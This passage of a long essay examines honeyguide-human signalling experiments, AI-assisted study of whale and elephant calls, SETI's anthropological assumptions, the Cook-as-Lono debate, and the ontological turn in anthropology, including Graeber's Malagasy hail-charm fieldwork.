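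Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg tested these predictions in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016). Spottiswoode and two honey-hunters made 72 walks of 15 minutes through the bush without talking, while a speaker repeated a recorded sound. On 24 walks it played the honey-hunters' call, on 24 it played human words such as a man's name or the Yao word for honey, and on 24 it played a dove. Why Evolution Is True's *Honeyguides and humans* (2016) reports that a honeyguide began guiding on 66.7 per cent of walks with the call, 25 per cent with words and 33.3 per cent with the dove. It also reports that the party reached a nest on 54.2 per cent of walks with the call and 16.7 per cent with each other sound. The loudness of the recordings didn't explain the difference.

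The experiment strongly supports the claim that the call attracts honeyguides, but gives weaker support to the claim that it keeps their attention. The percentages represent 13 of the 16 walks on which a bird responded to the call and then led to a nest, compared with 8 of the 14 on which a bird responded to another sound. With so few walks, that difference could easily be chance.

### Local calls and foreign ones

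The Hadza of northern Tanzania, who live mainly by hunting and gathering, attract honeyguides with a melodic whistle. In *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023), Spottiswoode and Wood tested whether the birds in each place prefer the local sound. In both countries, they played the same recordings of the Yao call, the Hadza whistle, and men from both groups shouting their own names. They made 77 walks of 15 minutes in Mozambique and 75 walks of up to 30 minutes in Tanzania, where the land is drier and they expected fewer birds. The table shows how often a honeyguide began to guide them.

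| Sound played | Mozambique (Yao area) | Tanzania (Hadza area) |
|---|---|---|
| Yao trill and grunt | 73.1% (19 of 26 walks) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Hadza whistle | 25.9% (7 of 27) | 81.5% (22 of 27) |
| A man's name | 50% (12 of 24) | 26.1% (6 of 23) |

The most likely explanation is that honeyguides learn which sound local honey-hunters make. If they were born with a liking for both calls, both should have worked in both places. The researchers also measured how much the recordings faded between 3 and 30 metres, and found no sign that each call carries better in its home landscape. Honeyguides can't learn the sound from their parents, because they lay their eggs in other species' nests. They may learn from their own successes or by watching other honeyguides, which gather to eat leftover wax, but nobody has yet tested which.

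The Mozambican result is less clear than the Tanzanian one, because honeyguides in Mozambique also responded on half of the walks when names were played, and the difference between their responses to names and to the Yao call was not statistically significant on its own. Spottiswoode and Wood suggest that names may sound more like the Yao call than like a whistle. Another possibility is that almost anyone a bird hears in the Niassa reserve may want honey, whereas the Hadza share their land with Datoga herders, who buy honey instead of hunting for it. The honey-hunters were also always the first to notice a guiding bird, and because they could hear which recording was playing, they might have searched harder during their own call. But honeyguides are conspicuous when they guide, so the hunters probably missed few.

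The birds' preferences give people a reason to keep to the local call. In earlier research, Hadza honey-hunters found 3.3 nests an hour with a honeyguide's help and 0.5 without it. If a man's whistle has an 81 per cent chance of attracting a guide, he can expect to find 0.81 × 3.3 + 0.19 × 0.5, or about 2.8 nests an hour. With the Yao call, which has a 24 per cent chance, he could expect about 1.2. Honey-hunters had also told the researchers that anyone who abandons the traditional call finds less honey.

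The call may not mean to the bird what it means to the Yao. Spottiswoode paraphrases the exchange as "I am looking for honey" and "Here it is", but a honeyguide that had only learned that wax often follows a certain sound would behave the same way. The experiments show that the birds distinguish the signals and act on them, but not whether they have a concept of a friend.

### The bird's revenge

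Honey-hunters in several parts of Africa say that if a person leaves a honeyguide no wax, the bird may punish him by leading him to a lion or a snake. Such a bird would be a person in the same sense as the Eveny's prey, because it could hold people to account. The Yao say that an unrewarded bird may lead people to dangerous animals, but they also say that a bird that does so is warning them.

In *To Bees or Not to Bees*, Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025) looked for evidence that honeyguides punish people for not leaving them wax. Musaji Muamedi is a Yao honey-hunter. On 4 of 108 occasions in 2018, honeyguides led the team to three snakes and a dead mammal rather than bees. One bird led them 838 metres and then fell silent near a puff adder, as honeyguides do near a nest. The researchers compared these four trips with seven that ended at bees, counting how often people had harvested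 nests nearby in the previous week and so left wax. The trips to other animals were no more likely than the trips to bees to follow a missed reward. The researchers think the birds probably misremembered where a nest was.

Four cases are too few to rule punishment out, and the team couldn't tell whether the birds they followed had previously gone unrewarded. But a dead mammal would be an odd punishment or warning. The researchers add that honeyguides may benefit from the belief in punishment even if it is false, since people who fear revenge leave more wax.

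### Clicks and rumbles

People have no tradition of calling sperm whales that biologists could test in this way. Several groups instead use AI to search for patterns in recordings of animals. Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative, studies codas, the short bursts of clicks that sperm whales exchange. In the Berggruen Institute's *The Political Possibilities of Whale Translation*, CETI's founder David Gruber describes an analysis, published in 2024, of nearly 9,000 codas from the eastern Caribbean. The researchers found that codas vary in four ways: the pattern of gaps between clicks, the overall length, gradual stretching or shortening from one coda to the next, and the addition of an extra click. Whales can combine these features freely, which gives them a large stock of distinguishable codas.

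Gruber's colleagues called this a "phonetic alphabet", but he said they had yet to study how whales use it to convey meaning. A 2025 paper reported differences in resonance and compared them to vowels, a comparison that Atmos' *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?* describes as controversial. Researchers have also trained a program called WhAM to produce artificial codas, which doesn't require anyone to know what a coda means.

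The Earth Species Project, a non-profit, develops AI models that work across many species. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists a paper from that year on using what a model has learned from human speech to analyse animal sounds. The group also studies particular animals, and in 2025 it completed a pilot season with killer whales. AI models like the group's can save biologists months of sorting recordings, but someone still has to find out what the calls do.

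Nautilus' *AI Could Help Humans Understand Animals* mentions work led by Michael Pardo, whose 2024 study examined 469 rumbles that African elephants in Kenya had addressed to one another. A machine-learning program identified the intended recipient of 27.5 per cent of the rumbles, compared with about 8 per cent when it was given meaningless data. The researchers then played recordings to 17 wild elephants, which approached the speaker and called back sooner when the rumble had originally been meant for them. This suggests that elephants use something like names, although the program failed to identify the recipient of most calls. The playback makes the study persuasive because the elephants' behaviour confirmed a pattern that the program might have found by accident.

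### Translation without a dictionary

People hope to translate animal communication partly because programs have learned to translate human languages. Wild Animal Initiative's *AI is learning to talk to wild animals* explains that in 2017 researchers taught programs to translate between two languages without giving them any matched words. A program represents each word as a point and places words that often occur together near each other. "Mother" is near "child" in English, and their Spanish equivalents are near each other too. The two sets of points have similar shapes, so the program can lay one over the other to find likely translations.

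The method works because people who speak different languages talk about many of the same things. Sperm whales hunt squid in the dark by listening for echoes, and nobody knows whether their codas divide up the world in a way that English words could match. A program could still find the best available fit between codas and words, but the fit alone would not show that the translation was right. The result might be an equivocation of the kind Viveiros de Castro described, with no ethnographer to notice it. Biologists working on the problem recognise that recordings aren't enough. In the University of St Andrews' *The code breakers*, the bat expert Sonja Vernes says that researchers need to know "who talks to whom", and under what conditions, and Malinowski wanted the same information about Trobrianders.

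Courtney Handman, who has also studied missionaries' efforts to teach people in Papua New Guinea to communicate with God, questions the idea of translation itself. In a November 2025 talk, *For every species, a language*, she observed that scientists, activists and app builders now argue that every species has a "language" that machine learning can reveal. Some hope this will let humans and animals share concepts, and even take part in wider democracies together. These people stretch the definition of language to cover more kinds of signal but still insist that animals have language, and Handman asks what they gain by keeping the word. She published an article on the subject, *Animal translations*, in 2026.

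In their introduction to the collection that includes Handman's article, Keane and Nakassis connect present-day AI with Enlightenment philosophers' hope of finding a universal language, a single system that could express any thought clearly. Anyone who used AI to turn every animal's signals into English would be assuming something similar, that a whale's concerns come in units that English has words for.

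Handman's criticism resembles the objection to Kohn. If any patterned signal counts as language, then every species that signals has a language by definition, and no recording could show otherwise. Her criticism weakens broad claims about animal languages more than it weakens particular findings. The elephants Pardo studied responded to calls meant for them, and that finding holds whether or not the calls count as language.

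The word "language" matters more in politics. In the Berggruen conversation, Gruber said that he spent years trying to interest people in corals, without much success, and was astonished by the response when he began to talk about whales. The political theorist Robyn Eckersley replied that likeness to humans can make people care about an animal, but that worms, bacteria and grasses bear little resemblance to us. People who want to protect other species because they have languages will need another reason to protect corals.

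## Extraterrestrial intelligence: reasoning about minds nobody has met

Scientists looking for intelligent life on other planets have no subjects to test their ideas on, unlike biologists, who can play an elephant what they think is its name and watch how it responds. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) began in 1960, when the astronomer Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope in West Virginia at two Sun-like stars. He tuned it to a frequency that hydrogen emits, because he hoped that astronomers on other planets would think of it too. No one has confirmed a signal. Claims about possible senders therefore rest on reasoning from life on Earth, and anthropologists have spent much of their time in SETI examining that reasoning.

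### From Byurakan to NASA

The fullest collection of their work is Vakoch's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2014), which NASA published. In it, the historian Steven Dick recalls that social scientists played no important part in SETI's first decade. In 1971 the American and Soviet academies of sciences sponsored a meeting at the Byurakan observatory in Soviet Armenia. The organisers invited two anthropologists, Kent Flannery and Richard Lee, and the historian William McNeill. The three debated with the natural scientists about how technological societies arise, without reaching a conclusion.

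Three years later, the American Anthropological Association held a symposium on cultures beyond the Earth. Only two of the resulting book's eight authors were anthropologists. Sol Tax, a contributor, argued that imagining non-human cultures would sharpen the questions people ask about human ones, even if nobody ever met any.

Ben Finney's approach was closer to fieldwork. He had studied Polynesian migration by sailing a reconstructed canoe from Hawaii to Tahiti. In the mid-1980s he spent a little over a year in a trailer at a NASA research centre, studying SETI scientists as he would any other culture. He interviewed them and listened to them argue. He thought their quest was noble, but he came to distrust their analogies, which they drew mainly from Western history.

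### Old societies and wise ones

Drake proposed an equation for *N*, the number of societies in the galaxy that we could detect now. In a shortened form it is *N* = *B* × *L*, where *B* is the number of societies that begin transmitting each year and *L* is the average number of years they keep transmitting. If one society starts every ten years and each transmits for 1,000 years, there are 100 at any moment. If each transmits for ten million years, there are a million. Astronomers can estimate some of what goes into *B*, such as how often stars form, but estimating *L* requires reasoning about societies.

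SETI scientists usually expect any sender to be much older than we are, for a good reason. Suppose that 99 societies in 100 transmit for a century and then stop, while the other one continues for a million years. The 99 transmit for a total of 9,900 years and the other for a million, so about 99 per cent of the societies transmitting at any moment are long-lived ones. The argument requires that some societies last that long. It also concerns only their age, but people have often inferred their character too. When Senator William Proxmire mocked NASA's search as a waste of money in 1978, the astronomer Carl Sagan won him over by saying that a signal would prove that civilisations can survive their "technological adolescence". The phrase implies that societies grow up along one path, as Tylor thought.

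In *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, the Canadian anthropologist Kathryn Denning (2006) examined such assumptions. She noticed that some scientists plot selected milestones of human history on a graph, find a smooth curve, and extend it into the future. One had extended it to other planets. The curve may be smooth because the scientists left out events that didn't fit. She also cited archaeological research suggesting that the first farming and large settlements, which look like the first step of progress, were a last resort after a changing environment had ruined a way of life people preferred.

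Denning pointed out that nobody is competent in extraterrestrial societies, so she did not conclude that astronomers should leave culture to the anthropologists. But her criticism does undermine a NASA workshop's estimate from the 1970s, based on one planet, that a planet with life had a 1 in 100 chance of developing both intelligence and technology. Some expect the senders to resemble us, while Dick goes to the other extreme and suggests that they may have become machines after millions of years of cultural change. He is right that they will have changed, but that is no reason to expect machines rather than anything else.

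### A message with no elevator

The literary theorist Richard Saint-Gelais, another contributor to Vakoch's volume, sometimes draws two triangles on a blackboard, base to base, one pointing left and the other right. His students are baffled until he asks them to imagine seeing the drawing in an elevator, where it marks the button that opens the doors. An interstellar message would arrive without a familiar context like this, so its sender would have to include instructions for reading it, but those instructions would also consist of signs that the recipient would have to interpret.

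The French astronomer Jean Heidmann proposed transmitting the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to extraterrestrials, arguing that the text has regular patterns and the pictures would explain the words. Denning replied that reading and interpreting pictures are not universal skills even among humans. Anyone who receives a drawing of a person must guess that it is a picture, that the black part is the figure and the white part the background, and that the figure represents the sender.

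In appealing to patterns, Heidmann confuses repairing a message with translating it. Every language is partly predictable, so a reader of English can restore the missing letter in "the c_t sat on the mat". A program with no prior knowledge of English could learn to do the same from enough text. An alien reader could also learn these patterns and restore the letter without learning what a cat is. Programs that match two human languages without a dictionary would face the same difficulty with aliens as with sperm whales.

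Sagan thought that mathematics and science would provide the missing common ground, since the laws of nature are the same everywhere. McNeill considered the idea of a universal mathematics rather chauvinistic, and Denning recommends studying the varied mathematical systems that humans have developed. Sagan is partly right. Anyone who builds a working radio transmitter must have some way of handling quantities that gives the same results as ours for how radio waves behave. We might not be able to follow their notation, but a series of pulses that counted out the prime numbers would be hard to mistake for anything natural.

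Going from numbers to everything else is harder. Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley illustrate this with the inscriptions of the ancient Maya of Central America. Scholars worked out the numerals early (a dot for one, a bar for five) and then the calendar. This success encouraged the mistaken belief that all the signs stood directly for ideas, independently of any spoken language, and some scholars thought a carved altar at Copán, which shows sixteen kings, depicted a congress of astronomers. The texts became readable only after the Russian scholar Yuri Knorozov argued in 1952 that the signs recorded the sounds and words of a Mayan language, which researchers could compare with the Mayan languages that people still speak.

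Finney presented the Maya case to a SETI session in Jerusalem in 1994, and members of the audience lectured him on prime numbers. A better reply would have been that the Maya did not carve their inscriptions for strangers, whereas a sender who wanted strangers to understand could start with arithmetic, go on to the chemical elements and build from there. Mathematicians have designed languages on this plan since 1960. It might well work for chemistry, because both sides have hydrogen, but it can't explain kings unless both sides have them.

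Vakoch has proposed a different kind of lesson, a series of pictures of a human figure raising and lowering an arm, with symbols for the figure, the action and its speed. Recipients could guess what a symbol meant and check the guess against the next picture. Saint-Gelais approves of the idea and suggests testing it first on people who do not know the answer. If they fail, the message is a bad one, but they may succeed because they have arms themselves, which extraterrestrial recipients may not.

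### Elf-shot

Somebody might recognise that a signal was deliberate without understanding it. The archaeologist Paul Wason observes that no one doubts that people painted the Palaeolithic cave paintings of Europe, even though no one knows what they mean.

But even this more modest inference has gone wrong. In the sixteenth century many Europeans called the prehistoric stone tools they found "elf-shot" or fairy arrows. The Italian naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi thought the stones formed naturally, when thunder and lightning mixed with metallic matter in dark clouds and hardened like brick. Other scholars recognized them as human tools by comparing them with tools that Native Americans used. Wason credits the believers in elves with at least seeing that somebody had made the stones.

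People who recognised that arrowheads had makers may have been right by luck. If we are quick to see agents everywhere, as Guthrie thinks, we will be right about arrowheads and wrong about many other things. In 1967 astronomers in Cambridge picked up radio pulses so regular that they half-jokingly labelled the source LGM, for "little green men". They established that it was a spinning star after finding more such sources and a physical process that could produce the pulses. A claimed message would have to be checked in the same way.

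### Columbus and other precedents

Most people who wonder what would follow the discovery of extraterrestrial intelligence imagine ships arriving. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned against advertising our existence, citing Columbus as an example. According to The Space Review, the encounters that followed Columbus's voyage reduced some native populations by up to 90 per cent, but Denning considers such history a poor model for meeting extraterrestrials.

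She gives her reasons in her chapter for Vakoch. Analogies persuade easily, and people stretch them too far. Writers can use a single case to illustrate what they already believe. Those who expect the worst can cite Columbus, while optimists can cite medieval Europeans' recovery of ancient Greek learning, a favourite example in SETI circles, in which a younger civilisation profits from a dead one at no risk. Finney and Bentley object that the Greeks, their Arab and Jewish translators and the Europeans were culturally close and could learn one another's languages.

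The means of contact also matters. European conquerors brought soldiers and smallpox and found local allies, but a radio signal brings none of these. In the early 1990s, a group of historians and scientists advising NASA recommended studying how ideas have passed between cultures in preference to studying physical encounters. Ideas can also do damage, usually through people in the receiving culture who find them useful.

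Denning's remedy is to compare many cases and look for patterns. The anthropologist Douglas Raybeck does this on a small scale with Japan, China, the Iroquois, the Aztecs and the Māori, and finds that openness to foreigners served the Japanese well but failed to save the Iroquois. Such comparisons are a good way to avoid relying too heavily on the example of Columbus, but every case still has humans on both sides.

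Wason thinks archaeologists cannot do without analogy, and the stone tools support his view, because it took a comparison with living people to identify them. The same is true of SETI, since someone who refuses to compare aliens with conquistadors but expects them to use radio is still generalising from humans. An analogy can show that an outcome is possible and suggest what to look for, but it can't show how likely the outcome is. Most of the trouble comes from using analogies to estimate that likelihood.

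### What the Hawaiians took Cook to be

Even if a meeting took place and left plenty of records, it might still be unclear what one side had thought the other was. Captain James Cook anchored at Kealakekua Bay, on the island of Hawaii, in January 1779. Huge crowds met his two ships. Priests led him to a temple, wrapped him in red cloth, and called him Lono, the name of a god of peace and fertility. He left in early February, but a storm damaged a mast and he came back a week later to a much cooler welcome. When Hawaiians took one of his boats, he went ashore to seize their king as a hostage, and they killed him.

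Marshall Sahlins argued in the 1980s that the Hawaiians had received Cook as the god Lono. Cook had arrived during the Makahiki, the season when priests carried Lono's image clockwise around the island, and his ships had sailed around it in the same direction. The image was a pole with a crosspiece, hung with white cloth, rather like a mast and sail. At the end of the season the god was supposed to depart and leave the king in charge. Cook left more or less on time, but his return disrupted this ritual order.

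In *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992), the Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere replied that the idea of natives mistaking Europeans for gods is a European myth. Hawaiians could see that Cook was a foreigner who spoke no Hawaiian and knew nothing of their rites. In his view, they gave Cook the name and rank of a chief, partly because their king was at war with Maui and could use an ally with guns, and made him a god only after his death, as they did with chiefs of their own. In a 1995 book, Sahlins accused Obeyesekere of crediting Hawaiians with European common sense while ignoring what they had said and done. Since Hawaiian chiefs could embody gods, Sahlins argued, Cook's human body did not rule out his being one.

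Sahlins and Obeyesekere were reading the same evidence. Cook's officers kept detailed journals but understood little Hawaiian. The Hawaiian accounts were written decades later by Christian converts, who often had missionary teachers. After Cook's death, two Hawaiians brought a piece of his body to the ships and asked when Lono would come back and what he would do to them. Sahlins could take this as proof that Hawaiians had seen Cook as the god Lono while he was alive. For Obeyesekere, it was compatible with their having seen him as a chief who became a god only when he died.

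Sahlins's account explains more of the ritual detail, including the timing, which a simple alliance would not require. But the priests' ceremony is evidence of public conduct, and Malinowski had learned among the Trobrianders not to infer private opinion from ceremony. A priest, a warrior and a woman who had spent a night on board may each have seen Cook differently. "Lono" could also have been an equivocation of the sort Viveiros de Castro described, with the sailors hearing a name or a title where Hawaiians meant something English had no word for. All this uncertainty remains even though both groups were human and ate together for weeks.

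### "Contact", "civilisation", "intelligence"

In his critique of SETI, *From Interstellar Imperialism to Celestial Wayfinding*, the anthropologist William Lempert (2021) also turns to Cook. He compares the search with Cook's first voyage, which left England in 1768 to observe Venus crossing the Sun from Tahiti. Astronomers used the measurement to estimate the distance from the Earth to the Sun to within 1 per cent of the modern figure. The president of the Royal Society told Cook not to claim any land, but the Crown gave him sealed orders to look for a southern continent and annex what he could. Cook worried about spreading disease in Tahiti, and went on to open New Zealand and Australia to colonisation.

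The comparison is a good warning about who pays for science and what else they want from it. It is weaker as a forecast, because using a telescope only to listen for signals doesn't involve landing anywhere. Lempert's case is stronger against plans to settle other planets, whose supporters talk openly of frontiers and colonies.

In 2018 Breakthrough Listen, a large privately funded search, asked Lempert and three other scholars in Indigenous studies what its scientists should know about making contact. The organisers wanted about three pages. Shorter and TallBear recall in *Introduction to Settler Science and the Ethics of Contact* that the group first wrote thirteen. The scholars later published their text unedited as *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement* (Atalay, Lempert and colleagues 2021), and added that they had felt unheard.

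They objected to the project's vocabulary. They argued that intelligence tests measure individuals, so it makes no sense to call a whole civilisation intelligent, and that skill at long-range signalling doesn't make a society "more advanced" in anything else. They agreed with the astronomer Jill Tarter that the search is really for technology. This criticism is easy to accept, since a radio telescope would detect a transmitter but not its builders' wisdom, and the scientists would only have to give up the word "intelligence".

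David Shorter, one of the four, proposed thinking of contact as a long phase that begins when one side starts watching and listening. Cook's death fits this description, because his ships had called at Kauai, another Hawaiian island, a year before they reached Kealakekua Bay, and people at the bay may have been discussing him for months. If contact begins with listening, the ethics of contact apply from that point. Atalay and colleagues called the intention to make contact, as it stood, immoral, and asked the project to publish its principles, including a right for any form of life to refuse contact.

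That verdict seems too strong for a project that only receives signals. Nobody has explained how picking up a signal that left its source centuries ago could injure the sender. The verdict is more convincing when applied to people who transmit, because they act on behalf of everyone on Earth and cannot take the message back. The four scholars could not agree on a single perspective, and they asked how anyone could then compose one message for the planet. Like Hawking, they relied on colonial history, so Denning's doubts about its predictive value also apply to them. But a precaution needs less support than a prediction. It is justified if the harm could happen and taking care requires little effort.

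The group also wanted scientists to assume that anything they encounter is alive until they can show it isn't. It suggested that Indigenous peoples generally disagree with Western scientists about what is alive. Its reading list included Hallowell, whose Ojibwa acquaintance Alec Keeper was more cautious than the group and counted only some stones as alive.

### People who say they have met them

Some people believe that humans have already had contact with extraterrestrials, and ethnographers have worked with them since the 1990s, much as Luhrmann worked with people who hear God. Debbora Battaglia, who edited the collection *E.T. Culture* (2005), studied the Raëlians, a movement whose members believe that visitors from another planet created life on Earth by genetic engineering. In 2002 a company linked to the movement announced that it had cloned a baby, but it never produced any evidence.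 Battaglia was interested in how Raëlians used science and publicity to make their account of human origins seem like a description of the near future.

Susan Lepselter spent time with a support group for abductees in Texas and with people who lived near Area 51, the secret air base in Nevada. In *The Resonance of Unseen Things* (2016), she describes how their stories echo one another and much older American stories about settlers taken captive by Native Americans. The tellers often felt that everything was connected but couldn't say how. Lepselter did not try to decide what had happened to them. Psychologists have suggested that some abduction stories begin with sleep paralysis, in which a person wakes unable to move and may sense someone in the room. But sleep paralysis was common among the Americans in Luhrmann's five-country project, and very few people report aliens. Paralysis could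 at most explain the raw experience, and a person would still need to have learned to interpret it as aliens instead of demons.

Diana Pasulka, a scholar of religion, wrote about scientists and technology entrepreneurs who believe in extraterrestrial visitors. For *American Cosmic* (2019), she went blindfolded with one of them to a place in New Mexico where he believed a craft had crashed, and they collected fragments there. She compares such objects with religious relics and treats belief in UFOs as a new form of religion. In a review of Paul Gutjahr's *Faith in Space* (2026), a book about American religious belief in extraterrestrial life, Jeffrey Kripal writes that the controversy over UFOs has been intensifying in Congress and in university laboratories.

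Pasulka's comparison explains why people treasure the fragments, whether they came from a spacecraft or a weather balloon. But unlike a voice in prayer, a fragment can be tested in a laboratory, where its composition can be measured and compared with metals made on Earth. An unusual result would still need an explanation, and people could still keep the piece as a relic if the result were ordinary.

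## What a relationship can prove about the other party

A laboratory can test a metal fragment whatever its owner believes about it. People's dealings with bears, gods and hills are harder to use as evidence, but many readers of ethnography draw conclusions from them about the bears, gods and hills themselves. Their argument has four steps, in which X stands for any non-human being:

1. A people deals with X as a person.
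2. An ethnographer should not use their own assumptions to explain this away.
3. So X is a person in that people's world.
4. So X has a mind.

The argument draws a conclusion about what X is like from how people behave. Ethnographers are well placed to establish how people behave, provided they say which people they mean and how far those people agree. But the conclusion also requires a premise about X, and it isn't obvious where the argument supplies one.

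### Taking peccaries seriously

Evans-Pritchard wrote that witches, as the Azande conceive them, cannot exist, and then explained how sensible people could go on believing in them. Lévi-Strauss similarly held that we can learn a great deal from myths about the societies that tell them, but nothing about the nature of reality. On this approach, an anthropologist who hears an Amazonian hunter say that peccaries are human learns only about the hunter.

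In *The Relative Native*, Viveiros de Castro (2015) recalls that Isabella Lepri, a student working with the Ese Eja of the Bolivian Amazon, asked him whether he believed that peccaries are human. He said that he didn't, but that as an anthropologist he took the idea seriously. She asked how he could take people seriously if he only pretended to believe them. Her question eventually led him to conclude that belief was the wrong thing to ask about, and that an anthropologist who wonders whether to believe the hunter might as well wonder whether the number two is tall. Anthropologists already think they know that peccaries aren't human, but they don't know what the hunter means by "human" if the word includes peccaries, or what he thinks he is eating when he eats one.

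This is good advice for research, because an ethnographer who stops at "false" won't find out what the hunter meant. But the comparison with the number two goes too far. Viveiros de Castro lists some Amazonian ideas about peccaries: they travel in packs, have a leader, appear without warning, and live in huge underground villages. A biologist could check whether a pack has a leader. So some of what people mean by calling peccaries human may be true or false of the animals, even if the rest is a way of classifying them.

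He also retells a story from the anthropologist Peter Gow, who worked with the Piro of the Peruvian Amazon. A mission teacher urged a Piro woman to prepare her baby's food with boiled water, and the woman replied that boiled water causes diarrhoea. The teacher laughed and explained that unboiled water does. The woman said that might be true for people from Lima, but "our bodies are different from your bodies". Gow argued that an ethnographer who decides at the outset what this exchange means can't understand it. He added that he himself did not think children should drink unboiled water.

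Gow could see, once he set aside the teacher's assumptions, that the woman was applying a general idea about bodies, the same idea that underlies perspectivism. He couldn't learn from this which water would make the baby ill. To find that out, someone would have to compare children who drank boiled water with children who did not. The woman might have noticed something real, for instance if families kept their boiled water in dirty pots. An ethnographer who refuses to explain her statement away still leaves open whether she was right.

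### "In their world"

The step from "they treat X as a person" to "X is a person in their world" owes much to a movement called the ontological turn, which took its name from a 2007 collection edited by Amiria Henare, Martin Holbraad and Sari Wastell. *Thinking Through Things* proposed treating the deepest differences between peoples as differences between worlds. Anthropologists had usually assumed that there is one world, which peoples represent differently. Holbraad, for example, studied Cuban diviners who say that the powder they use is power. He asked what powder and power would have to be for the statement to make sense, rather than why the diviners believe it.

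As a method, the ontological turn is a disciplined use of the imagination. Holbraad, Pedersen and Viveiros de Castro (2014), in *The Politics of Ontology*, call it a "technology of description" and illustrate it with peoples who are said to have cyclical time, in which the past returns to become the present. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, because a past that returns is not past. A relativist would only report the idea, but Holbraad and his colleagues would rework the concepts of past and present until they could say what cyclical time might be. They advise anthropologists neither to dismiss other people's possibilities as fantasies nor to imagine that those possibilities will become real for the anthropologist. Used this way, "X is a person in their world" describes a concept, just as a historian can describe phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped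 from burning things, without implying that it existed.

Some members of the movement have also made a claim about reality. The introduction to *Thinking Through Things* declared that concepts and things "just are one and the same". The American anthropologist David Graeber (2015), in *Radical alterity is just another way of saying "reality"*, called this an extreme form of idealism, the view that ideas make up reality. He conceded that nobody in the movement thinks water runs uphill in some places, or that tapirs would live in villages even if no Amazonian had ever said so. In the movement's view, each world exists only in relation to the people who describe it.

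The word "ontology" has two uses that are easy to confuse. *Practical Ontologies* points out that Viveiros de Castro uses it for what a people presupposes, while Andrew Pickering, who studies science, uses it for how the world itself changes as humans and non-humans act on each other. At a 2008 debate in Manchester, anthropologists voted 39 to 19 against the motion that ontology is just another word for culture.

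The phrase "in that people's world" has the same double meaning. If it means that these people consider X a person, it repeats the first step of the argument. If it means that X really is a person, but only where they live, nothing the ethnographer observed supports it. The argument seems to work because readers accept the phrase in the first sense and then draw a conclusion that needs the second.

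Saying "in your world, perhaps" can also be a polite way of not listening. Holbraad saw it as an advantage that his approach leaves anthropologists' own common sense about stones untouched, since a stone in the other world is a different thing. Graeber objected that a Cuban diviner could then never tell a scientist anything about the world they share. Lawres and Sanger (2022) raise a related problem in *Recentering the Turn*. These archaeologists want colleagues to rely less on European philosophers such as Heidegger and more on Native American ones, who describe non-human persons as part of their own experience. According to these Native American philosophers, a feather and a sprig of tobacco can act on each other when no human is there. That is a claim about feathers and tobacco, and "in your world, perhaps" doesn't answer it. Agreeing or disagreeing, with reasons, would take the claim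 more seriously.

### The charm against hail

Graeber and Viveiros de Castro argued over hail charms in highland Madagascar, where Graeber did fieldwork between 1989 and 1991. People near the village of Betafo used the charms to protect their crops. In a 2005 essay, Graeber wrote that one of them, Ravololona, "cannot really prevent hail from falling on anyone's crops". Viveiros de Castro criticised the remark in a 2014 lecture, published as *Who is afraid of the ontological wolf?* (2015). He thought Graeber was applying Evans-Pritchard's verdict on witches to magical power as "the Merina" conceive it, and doubted that the Merina would agree.

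Graeber replied that nobody he met called themselves Merina, and that people in Betafo said such things about Ravololona all the time. Many considered it a fraud. They said the same of Ravatomaina, their own village's charm, which belonged to an old astrologer named Ratsizafy and was supposed to push the hail onto its rival's fields. Most added that other charms probably worked, though a few denied that any did. People argued about this for entertainment. A teenager named Narcisse told Graeber that when his family moved to the village, the neighbours had tried to make him ill with harmful medicine, but it failed because he didn't believe in that sort of nonsense. His sister Nivo said she had thought she didn't believe in it either, but she must, because she kept getting sick.

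Their practice also conflicted with their stated beliefs about medicine. Almost everyone agreed that medicine could not affect a person who didn't believe in it, and some said it harmed only people who knew someone was using it on them. Yet people who fell ill went to a curer to find out who had secretly used it against them. Graeber thought anthropologists usually leave such doubts and contradictions out of their accounts, or dismiss them as the effect of Western schooling.

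Graeber's material is evidence against the charge that he had overruled the villagers. It also shows that the phrase "a people deals with X as a person" can conceal a lot of disagreement, since neighbours, and even a brother and sister, disagreed about what they were dealing with. But it gives only limited support to a general denial of magic, because most of the doubters rejected a particular charm or curer and assumed that there were genuine ones elsewhere. Their views fit Graeber's sentence about Ravololona better than they fit the theory he built on it, that magical power exists only because people think it does.

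Graeber's second argument is more damaging to the ontological turn. When people in Betafo talked about spirits, he most often heard "I don't know". Even famous astrologers insisted that anyone who claimed to know what the spirits in charms were like was a liar or a fool. If a people's concepts determined what spirits are in their world, these astrologers should have been the least puzzled. Graeber drew on the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, who warned against confusing whether something exists with whether anyone can know about it. On this view, there is always more to reality than anyone can say, including Malagasy astrologers and physicists.

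He also argued that, in practice, an anthropologist who lets a people's concepts define their world has to decide whose concepts count. Among the Nuer of South Sudan, elders and prophets both have authority but sometimes disagree. If the anthropologist sides with one group, that group is given a power to define reality that it may never have claimed.

Viveiros de Castro's lecture suggests a reply. He argued that when worlds conflict there is no "exterior and superior arbiter", so an anthropologist who rules that a charm cannot work is taking one side and presenting it as neutral. Dierickx, who defends him in the French journal *Klesis*, adds that the method is to think with other people, not like them, so the anthropologist never claims to have entered their world. These are good reasons to be careful about how one announces a verdict, but they do not show that there is no fact of the matter.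 Two farmers who disagree about Ravololona can both look at the fields after a storm, even with no judge above them.

The farmers would need to compare many fields with and without charms, because a single field could easily mislead them. If hail hits a given field on average one year in ten, a useless charm has about a 73 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of appearing to succeed three years running. In early nineteenth-century Madagascar, King Radama I tried a simpler test by hiding objects in his palace and challenging the keepers of the royal charms to find them. Observers at the time wrote that the keepers always failed, but in later oral traditions the most powerful charms succeeded.

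### Standing without a mind, and a mind without standing

Even if everyone in a society agreed that X was a person, it would not follow that X has a mind. People can grant or withdraw the social standing of a person by agreement, but not a mental capacity. Harvey applies this idea of standing even to humans, who on his reading of Hallowell are persons when they act as their community thinks proper.

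A court can treat a company as a person, so a company can have standing without needing a mind. Its founders create it by registering documents, and a court may later dissolve it, but nobody supposes that a mind began and ended with it.

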